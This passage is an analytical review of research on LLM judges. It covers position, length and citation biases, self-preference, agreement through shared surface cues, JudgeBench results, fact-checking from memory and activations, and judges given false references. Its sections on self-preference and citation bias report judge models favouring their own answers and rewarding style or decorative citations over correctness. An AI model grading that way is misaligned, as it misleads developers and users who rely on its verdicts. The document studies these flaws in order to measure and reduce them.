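Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges put style ahead of factual accuracy. The comparison is less direct than it looks, because sarcasm affects every sentence while the error affects one fact. The judge also had no reference answer, so it may have missed many of the errors. If it did, the 13% reflects gaps in the judge's knowledge as well as a low weight on accuracy. The large penalty for brevity is also hard to interpret, because the model that shortened the answers may have cut useful explanation, even though it was told to keep every factual claim.

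In the same study, four judges marked each model's answers for style, correctness and other qualities, and gave an overall verdict. Style scores correlated with the overall result at 0.999, correctness at 0.881 and conciseness at 0.114. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, since a judge may give an answer a high mark for style because it prefers the answer overall.

Evidence on whether newer judges prefer longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from physicians. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a preference for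 longer answers in three of four judges.

None of these three results comes from editing answers to change only their length, so a longer medical answer may rank higher because it is more complete, which was one of the judges' criteria. Completeness doesn't as easily explain an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues also cite. Some judges still gave long answers high scores after the experimenters paired those answers with unrelated questions.

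In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source titles, citation markers and similar features to plain answers without adding relevant facts, so the correct verdict between the two versions was a tie. When judging 200 pairs based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

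Zhao and colleagues also tested each added feature separately. Source labels alone had a strong effect that extra length did not explain. The judges' explanations often described the cited answer as better supported or easier to verify, although the citations supported only claims that the plain answer also made.

The effect was much weaker when one answer was plainly wrong. The three judges chose the correct answer in at least 93.0% of these cases, even when the wrong answer had the citations. Presentation seems to matter most when a judge sees little other difference between the answers. But the errors were obvious, so the result is weaker evidence of how a judge behaves when it does not know the fact in question.

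### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a good model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher than people did. They had too little data to say whether this was a bias.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality first. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than one step. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The measure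 is

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer in both orders − baseline

For the baseline, the judge compared answers by two other models, again of equal quality. The researchers named one model as the target and counted how often the judge chose its answer in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference is 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, −0.229, because it chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%.

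Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Seven of the 20 often failed to choose the better answer even when the difference in quality was large, so their results mean little. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of almost zero, but only because it almost never gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Of the 13 more capable judges, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

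The baseline removes less of a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, than Yang and colleagues intend. Because the choice of target is arbitrary, a judge that always chose the longer answer would choose the target half the time. The baseline therefore measures only how often a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If LongCat writes in a style it would rate highly from any model, the method still counts its preference for that style as self-preference.

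The method also depends on the two models that decided which answers were equal, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts grouped answers by quality in a set of deliberately difficult cases, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs.

Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their measure is the average place that the other seven judges gave an answer, minus the place that its own model gave it. In the table below, the places follow from the reported win rates and differences:

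| Model | Average place from itself | Average place from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. However, the judges cannot be fairly ranked by how much they favoured themselves. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 about second, so it could not have favoured itself by much more than one place.

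The researchers did not tell the judges which model had written each answer. When they revealed the names, self-preference fell by only 0.09 places. When they asked for a ranking without the five scoring criteria, self-preference was almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The cause is therefore more likely to be something in the answers than the model's name or the wording of the criteria. It may be style. It may also be knowledge, because a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may write it in an answer and then accept it when judging.

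This second possibility means that self-preference is not always about form or always an error. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been right about some answers that the other judges underrated. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether it was.

Yang and colleagues found many judges that favoured other models' answers, while Ansari and colleagues found none. The two studies tested different models on different questions, and either difference could have affected the results. The size of the effect also varies by task. In *AgentLens*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same coding work by those two models. Changing the judge moved the scores by an average of about 4% of their full range, and both judges preferred GPT-5.5's work.

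### Agreement through shared surface cues

Judges from different companies can agree because they respond to the same surface features, so using several may not provide an independent check. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, while their scores for individual answers had an average correlation of 0.72.

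One task asked for an investment pitch for an education company in China after 2021. A model proposed an after-school tutoring business. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, both praising its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

Song and colleagues then had each judge write down what an expert would know about the task and which superficial features might mislead a judge. It used these notes to write its own scoring criteria and then scored the answer. Claude now cited the Chinese policy and gave the pitch 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised it for turning the policy into a competitive advantage.

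Claude's change shows that a judge can store a relevant fact but not use it until the prompt calls for such knowledge. In closed-book tests, Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it. A judging prompt with no question about the facts may widen this gap.

The new procedure made the judges agree less across all tasks. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.643 to 0.426 for answers by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.667 to 0.529 for answers by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from surface cues such as fluency and formatting.

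Song and colleagues' own follow-up suggests that agreement fell mostly because each judge wrote its own criteria under the new procedure, so the judges were no longer scoring the same qualities. When the researchers gave all judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but let each write the detailed criteria, the correlations rose from 0.224 to 0.543 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.254 to 0.702 for Qwen3-235B. They argue that shared headings push the judges back towards shared surface cues. But any raters, including good ones, will agree more if they score the same things. The study also did not vary the formatting or tone of the answers, so its evidence about these cues is less direct than that of Feuer and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues.

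The results by subject give better support for using knowledge. Correlations between judges rose by 0.22 for education tasks and 0.27 for academic ones, and fell by 0.06 for literature. This is the expected pattern if expert knowledge points judges to common standards in subjects that have them. But the study had no human labels, so it can't show that the new scores were more accurate.

### Which of these biases people share

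Copying a human bias is an error when a judge is deciding whether an answer is true, but some of the same behaviour is correct when the judge is predicting which answer people will prefer.

Feng and colleagues found that the order of the answers affects people's judgments too. This bias is an error for either question, since even a measure of which answer people prefer shouldn't depend on which one comes first.

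People also tend to prefer longer answers, as the votes used for AlpacaEval showed, but judges may favor length more than people do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) used a regression to estimate what GPT-4's verdicts would have been if both answers had been equally long. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. If GPT-4 had weighted length as Arena voters do, removing the effect of length should have made the rankings less similar.

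Feuer and colleagues also found signs that LLM judges and people differ. They compared the rankings of eight models on several tests. The ranking on LiveBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, correlated at 0.65 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena but at 0.51 with the ranking from GPT-4's verdicts on Arena-Hard. With only eight models, this difference could easily be due to chance.

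The preference for citations looks less human. Zhao and colleagues had two graduate students compare 200 pairs of model answers that differed naturally in how they displayed sources, and both students judged 183 equivalent. In another set of 100 pairs, where the answer without citations was slightly more specific, at least one annotator judged 96% of the pairs a tie, while GPT-5.5 chose the less specific answer with citations 50.5% of the time. However, both annotators were familiar with evaluating language systems, and citations might impress ordinary users more.

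Sycophancy has some basis in people's choices, but self-preference can't be copied from human raters in any simple way, because the people who compare chatbots' answers did not write them.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, looked at a broader similarity between people and models. They separated what a judge notices about two answers from how much weight it gives to each quality. Twenty-one LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness. Seven people did the same for a few attributes of 23 selected pairs. These are the rates of agreement on pairs that had divided the LLM judges:

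| | Agreement on the better answer | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 LLM judges, 11,524 pairs | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 7 people, 21 pairs | 57.6% | 92.8% |

For one pair of workout plans, the models agreed that one was more specific and the other more insightful, but split 8 to 11 over which was better. People showed the same pattern, so some disagreement between a judge and a person may reflect different priorities rather than an error by either. The human sample was very small, and the study did not test whether people share the models' position bias, preference for length or self-preference.

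### What remedies achieve

Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties prevents a judge from awarding wins by position, but it does not show which of the tied answers is better. Under this rule, three judges in *WARP* (2026) had ties in 46% to 71% of comparisons. Randomising the order avoids these ties and requires only one call per pair, but individual verdicts remain unreliable and the errors balance out only over many pairs. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three example judgments to the prompt, which quadrupled the cost. They did not adopt this method, partly because the examples might introduce new biases.

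Telling a judge to ignore a feature can also make it ignore differences that matter. Zhao and colleagues tested increasingly strict prompts on 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the one with citations left out a step of the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the complete answer. With the strictest prompt, which required a tie unless correctness differed, they chose it 2% and 11% of the time, respectively. Even a milder instruction to put correctness first reduced Claude's rate to 71.5%.

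Zhao and colleagues got better results by using one call to rewrite each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and omissions, and a second call to compare the records. The judges chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases, but the method cost more than five times as much as a single call. Since the records list omissions, much of the judging may already happen in the first call.

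To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of these. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first did not reliably help.

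Developers can also train a judge to ignore form. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model in stages, one of which used pairs of verdicts to teach it to disregard order, length and formatting. Agreement with human labels rose from 69.63% to 76.83%. Without that stage, agreement still reached 75.70%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the training. Agreement is also an indirect measure of bias, because human labels can contain some of the same biases.

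Cao and colleagues left the models unchanged and adjusted only the weights on their 87 attribute judgments to fit a dataset's labels. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting helps when a judge detects the relevant differences but weighs them differently from the intended users. It helps less with judgments of factual accuracy. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% for attributes in general. When they disagree about accuracy, at least one is wrong, and giving accuracy more weight would strengthen that judge's error.

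## Tests of judging correctness from memory

Researchers can test an LLM judge by first establishing which responses are correct, either by having experts mark them or by using a program to compare them with an answer key. The LLM then has to reach the same verdicts without seeing the marks, the key or any source document. When two judges disagree about which answer is more accurate, researchers can use the established verdicts to tell which judge is wrong, which they could not do from the judges' verdicts alone.

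### Wrong answers to problems a judge can solve

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with ten mathematics questions. GPT-4 compared answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. A trial counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem before grading, and 3 times when given a reference solution.

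Some of these failures occurred on problems GPT-4 could solve. It solved one elementary problem correctly when it saw only the question, but accepted a wrong answer to it when grading. Solving the problem before grading often didn't help, because GPT-4 repeated the mistakes in the answers it was about to grade. The reference solution helped because GPT-4 had written it without seeing the two answers.

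With so few trials, the difference between 6 and 3 could be luck, but the difference between 14 and 3 is too large to be. The test shows that a model can misjudge answers to a question it can answer itself, so its closed-book score is not a reliable estimate of how well it will judge.

### JudgeBench scores since 2024

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test from existing exam questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. Each of the 350 pairs contains one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Since the same model wrote both answers, differences in style give a judge little help. The pairs cover general knowledge (154, from college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry), logic puzzles (98), mathematics (56) and programming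 (42).

Judges saw each pair of answers in both orders. To pass, a judge had to choose the right answer both times, or choose it once and declare a tie once. GPT-4o passed on 50.9% of pairs with a plain prompt. A judge that tossed a coin for each order would pass on only 25%, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe GPT-4o's result as no better than random guessing. GPT-4o passed on 56.6% when the prompt had it write its own answer first.

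Scores have risen a great deal since then. The newest come from Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*.

| Judge | Tested by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tan and colleagues | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tan and colleagues | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | Tan and colleagues | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | Norman and colleagues | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Norman and colleagues | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Norman and colleagues | 95.6% |
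| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Norman and colleagues | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Subramanian | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6, without / with reasoning | Subramanian | 84.4% / 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Subramanian | 94.7% |

The three studies used different scoring rules. Norman and colleagues took one verdict per pair, and Subramanian averaged the results for the two orders of each pair. Both rules are more lenient than the original, which probably explains most of GPT-4o's ten-point gain between the first study and the second.

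Much of the real progress comes from having models reason before they give a verdict. When Subramanian had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, reason first, its score rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, although its parameters, and so its stored facts, were the same. Reasoning was slow, taking a median of nearly two minutes per verdict on a laptop. It can let a model work out an answer it never stored, and Calderon and colleagues found with WikiProfile that it can also help a model recall stored facts.

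In the early results, general knowledge remained the weakest category even with reasoning. GPT-4o scored 51% on it. o3-mini scored 68%, compared with 88% on mathematics, 90% on logic puzzles and 100% on programming. The gap must have narrowed since then, because Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on 5.3% of the whole set, or about 19 pairs. Even if all 19 were knowledge questions, it would have judged 88% of the knowledge questions correctly. Some of this improvement may come from leaked answers, because the exam questions have been public since 2024.

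Scores also depend on which model wrote the answers. A score of 95% means that a judge from 2026 can catch mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set in the same way from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's own score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. A developer whose judge is about as capable as the model it grades should expect results well below those in the table.

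Judges still make mistakes on other tasks. *AgentJudgeBench* covers 3,808 workflows in which a model must call software tools in the right order. On the hard workflows, every judge not given the correct solution levelled off at 77–82% accuracy, whatever its size.

### Questions that the judge gets wrong

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge fails on the same questions that it would answer wrongly, which JudgeBench does not show. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a company should account for telephones that it leases for two years from 1 April 2023, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The accounting standard allows companies to spread the total evenly for low-value items, so the expense for 2023 is nine months at $10,500 a year, or $7,875. A judge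 that has not learned this rule can approve a wrong answer even if it does the arithmetic correctly.

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The same professionals marked the responses to the finance questions. A response with any wrong part counted as incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

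Five of the six models then served as judges. Since each had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had not. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, or with an expert's answer. These are the kappas with the annotators when the judge had to pick the correct response from a pair:

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly: none / own / expert reference | Questions it answered wrongly: none / own / expert reference |
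|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.16 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / 0.88 / 0.91 | −0.08 / −0.08 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.14 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.56 |

If ties are ignored, a kappa of 0.86 means choosing the correct response about 93% of the time, and a kappa of 0.16 means about 58%. Zheng and colleagues' remedy of letting a judge write its own reference works only when the judge answers the question correctly. Putting GPT-4o's answer in the prompt improved the verdicts when the answer was right, but made the error part of the standard when it was wrong. None of the five judges did better with its own reference on questions it had answered wrongly.

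When the prompt included an expert's reference answer, GPT-4o's kappa on the questions it had answered incorrectly was 0.83. This suggests that it graded those questions worse without a reference mainly because it didn't know the answers, not because the responses were harder for any grader to judge. The split between questions GPT-4o answered correctly and incorrectly is somewhat rough, because it rests on a single attempt at each question, and a model may get a question wrong once that it usually gets right.

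Judges also passed more incorrect responses when the responses were their own. This supports the suspicion that self-preference comes partly from errors in a model's stored knowledge.

Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with expert reference answers than GPT-4o could without them. Verified answers from GPT-4o also helped, though less than the experts' answers. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers and 0.69 with the experts' answers. Some reward models, which are trained on preferences, and some judges without a reference were no better at finding the correct response than metrics that count the words a response shares with the expert's answer.

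Unchecked reference answers are risky. GPT-4 wrote the widely used reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were faulty, with either a wrong result or a right result from invalid reasoning. Even a correct reference does not guarantee a correct verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts their stored knowledge.

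The judges in this study are all models from 2024, and newer ones will answer more of the questions correctly. They may still judge badly on the questions they get wrong. Subramanian partly tests this with 14 decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question in one step and write no text. Eleven of the 14 scored between 90% and 93% on JudgeBench when given one short reference answer for each question, written by GPT-5.6. Kev-4B, with four billion parameters, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, above the 84.4% that GPT-5.6 scored as a judge without reasoning.

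The benefit did not extend to every task. When the same models had to pick the best of four responses on RewardBench 2, references made most weak judges more accurate but lowered the accuracy of Jev, one of the stronger judges, from 81.7% to 75.4%. With a reference, the decision model checks only whether a response's final answer agrees with it, and many requests probably have no single final answer. The study confirms the value of references for new judges, but it does not repeat Krumdick and colleagues' main comparison because Subramanian did not separate the questions a judge could answer from those it could not.

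### Whether checking is easier than answering

There are good reasons to expect a model to judge some answers correctly even when it cannot answer the question itself and has no correct reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that such a judge is not trustworthy, but checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, as with a finished sudoku. To answer a factual question, a model has to produce a whole name or number, while to check a claim it only has to choose between "true" and "false". Models also sometimes recognise facts that they cannot recall.

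*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, so that no model could have already learned them. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. Throughout training, they tested the models with questions ("What is the cure for …?") and with true and false claims to check. The training text only stated the facts and included neither kind of test.

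All the models could check the facts before they could state them. For a period during training, they were well above chance at telling true claims from false ones but produced almost no correct answers. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to check declined gradually and settled at a higher level.

The same gap appears in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the final scores of NBA basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model checks each claim separately, and its errors on the two claims are independent, the results are:

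| | Bob's claim rejected | Bob's claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's claim accepted | 70.4% | 9.6% |
| Alice's claim rejected | 17.6% | 2.4% |

A judge that tossed a coin whenever it accepted or rejected both claims would side with Alice 84% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 50% of scores recalled, because a coin toss picks the right person half the time, while a guess at a basketball score is almost never right. A judge that recalled half the scores and guessed on the rest would side with Alice 75% of the time, so checking has an advantage of about nine points here.

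The value of such a judge also depends on how many claims are false. Davidson and colleagues measure it by

value = (1 − α) × (share of true claims accepted) + α × (share of false claims rejected) − max(α, 1 − α)

where α is the share of claims that are false, and the last term is the score for always giving the more common verdict. With α at 0.5, GPT-5.4's value on the 2013 games is 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34. If only one claim in ten is false, it is 0.808 − 0.9 = −0.09, which is worse than accepting everything. In 1,000 such claims, the judge would catch 88 of the 100 false ones but also reject 180 true ones. Someone who wants to find errors might still accept that, but two out of three alarms would be false.

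Models are no better at checking facts than at recalling them when their training data contains too little about the subject. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither state nor check the winning lottery numbers of the early 2000s, and they could do both for heavily documented facts such as recent stock prices. The advantage of checking over recall is largest for facts that appear only a moderate number of times in the training data. A judge can therefore check some facts that it cannot recall, but not the rarest ones.

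A model judging from memory may also accept an outdated answer that it would not have written itself. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained the models again, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both versions when checking answers. Commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the weekly Billboard music chart. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later than to reject another song from the top ten.

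Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject false claims than of their ability to accept true ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest, declined to answer most questions about poorly covered facts, but was less ready to decline when asked to check a claim.

Tan and colleagues had tested the same idea directly on JudgeBench and found almost no advantage for judging. They compared how often each model solved a question with how often it picked the right answer from the pair:

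| Model | All questions: solve / judge | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 48.7% / 50.7% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 61.0% / 62.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 48.1% / 55.8% | 63.3% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 33.1% / 49.4% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

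Judging was easier than solving in mathematics but harder in programming. On knowledge questions, every judge did better than the solver, some only slightly. However, the judge chose between two answers while the solver chose among as many as ten, so guessing may explain the judges' advantage.

The studies differ in where the wrong answers came from. Davidson and colleagues altered correct facts, so the false score in a claim was unlikely to be the one GPT-5.4 would have given. Language models produced the wrong answers in JudgeBench and in Krumdick and colleagues' study, and a judge with similar training may make the same mistakes and therefore accept those answers as correct.

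Even so, on the questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa without a reference was 0.30, above the chance level of zero. It chose the correct response on perhaps 65% of those pairs, so Krumdick and colleagues' condition is a little too strict. By checking a given answer, a judge can assess some short facts that it could not supply itself, if its training text covered them moderately well. For problems with several steps, and for errors that models tend to share, a model's ability to answer the question is still the better guide to whether it can judge the responses. An accuracy of 65% is also too low for most uses, since guessing would give 50%.

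### Reading truth from a model's activations

A judge's stated verdict may not reflect everything the model has stored. As a model processes a sentence, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small classifier on these numbers, and it could tell true statements from false ones with moderate accuracy. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (2026), Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues compared 18 methods of checking single claims, using nine datasets and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini).

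Their own method, INTRA, has three steps. For each layer l, it combines the activations h of all the claim's tokens into a weighted average, with larger weights a for tokens that proved informative in training:

H_l = Σ a_i × h_l,i

A simple classifier with weights W then converts each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true:

p_l = 1 / (1 + e^−(W · H_l))

Finally, INTRA puts the probabilities from the middle layers on a common scale, written q, and adds them up with learned weights β and a constant b:

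score = Σ β_l × q(p_l) + b

In Llama, the middle layers are 11 to 22 of 32. The first and last layers contain less information about truth. A check takes about 0.06 seconds because the model doesn't write a verdict. Writing one takes 0.25 seconds, or 0.95 with a web search.

Each figure below is the percent chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would score 50. For a stated verdict, the model saw ten examples, wrote a short explanation and ended with "true" or "false". In the version with search, the prompt also contained five snippets from Google. All columns except the last are for Llama.

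| Claims | INTRA | Stated verdict | Stated verdict with search | GPT-4.1's stated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA: people and things, from famous to obscure | 89.3 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| WildHallucinations: subjects missing from Wikipedia | 73.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| AVeriTeC: real claims that people had checked | 66.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| X-Fact: real claims in 25 languages | 57.1 | 51.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
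| Average of all nine datasets | 77.7 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 84.0 |

Across the three models, INTRA scored an average of 73.3, compared with 72.0 for stated verdicts and 77.5 for stated verdicts with search. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that INTRA is the best method without search and generalises well.

The per-dataset results do not support the second part of that conclusion, because INTRA's overall lead comes entirely from PopQA, the dataset its classifiers were trained on. The PopQA test claims covered different subjects and used different question templates from the training claims, but they were the same kind of claim. On the other eight datasets, INTRA averages 71.7 across the three models, compared with 72.6 for stated verdicts and 77.7 for stated verdicts with search. INTRA still scores higher than stated verdicts on those datasets with Llama, but lower with Ministral and Phi-4-mini.

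The same caution applies to rare facts. On PopQA, INTRA did better than the other methods in all five bands of popularity, including the most obscure. The claims were Llama's answers to quiz questions, which are more often wrong when the subject is obscure, so a classifier could score well partly by detecting obscurity. INTRA's lead within each band suggests that it detects something more. However, on WildHallucinations, which also covers little-known subjects, INTRA scored 73.5 and the stated verdict 73.8. The evidence that activations reveal rare facts that a stated verdict misses therefore comes only from PopQA, the dataset on which INTRA was trained.

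These results are still evidence that a judge's verdict can understate what the model has stored. A small classifier raised Llama's score on PopQA by more than 16 points without adding any facts about the people in the test. Such a classifier could be useful to a developer who has a large set of similar claims and correct labels for some of them. However, the method needs access to a model's activations, which companies selling access to closed models generally do not provide. The study also tested it only on small models, and GPT-4.1's ordinary stated verdicts were better on average than anything the small models achieved, with or without search.

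Search mattered more than model size on X-Fact, a dataset of claims that people made in public life. Llama scored 73.3 with five search snippets, while GPT-4.1 scored 62.8 from memory. The small models had difficulty partly because they refused to give a verdict on up to 58% of claims in languages other than English. Finding evidence may also have been easy, because professional fact-checkers had already examined these claims and a snippet could come from one of their articles.

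## Experiments that change what the judge is shown

An LLM judge's prompt often includes material besides the question and answer, such as a reference answer, a source document, a record of changes or web search results. Researchers can change this material while keeping the question, the answer and the judge the same. Any change in the verdicts then shows how much the judge relies on the material rather than its own knowledge.

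### References that contradict the judge's beliefs

A judge with a reference answer is supposed to accept answers that agree with the reference and reject those that don't. *Judging Against the Reference* tests whether judges still do this when the reference contradicts what they have learned. The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each accepted answer with a false one. They also prepared two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false reference. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* is Shere Khan, and the false reference was Bing Russell, an American actor. The correct verdicts are:

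| | Candidate: Shere Khan | Candidate: Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: Bing Russell | Incorrect | Correct |

Thirteen models judged these combinations. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with false ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

An accuracy of 49.8% looks like guessing, but the two kinds of candidate give a different picture. These are results on SciQ:

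| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the answer matching the false reference | Rejected the true answer, as the false reference required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, with thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

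GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds. It seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, because it would have accepted the true answers if it had ignored the reference and judged from memory. Qwen 3 4B accepted most answers of both kinds, as if agreement with either were enough. The researchers' claim that judges disregard the reference describes Qwen 2.5 72B better than GPT-4o.

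The judges' beliefs seem to cause the problem. When the replacement reference was a judge's own wrong answer, the judge was about as accurate as with the original reference.

The researchers also conclude that greater capacity does not make judges more robust. This is true of size, since Qwen 2.5 lost 42.3 points on SciQ at seven billion parameters and 57.6 at 72 billion. But the conclusion does not extend to capability in general, because GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Built-in thinking also helped, especially in a larger model. With thinking, Qwen 3 30B's loss fell from 49.3 points to 13.8, while the four-billion-parameter version's fell only from 44.3 to 40.0.

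Asking for written reasoning in the prompt, by contrast, increased GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In the explanations that the researchers read, the model often generated arguments that the reference was wrong. An instruction to judge only by the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

These figures come from random replacements, which are often absurd. When GPT-5 wrote plausible false references, which are closer to the mistakes in a real answer key, GPT-4o lost 22.0 points on SciQ and GPT-5 lost 1.3.

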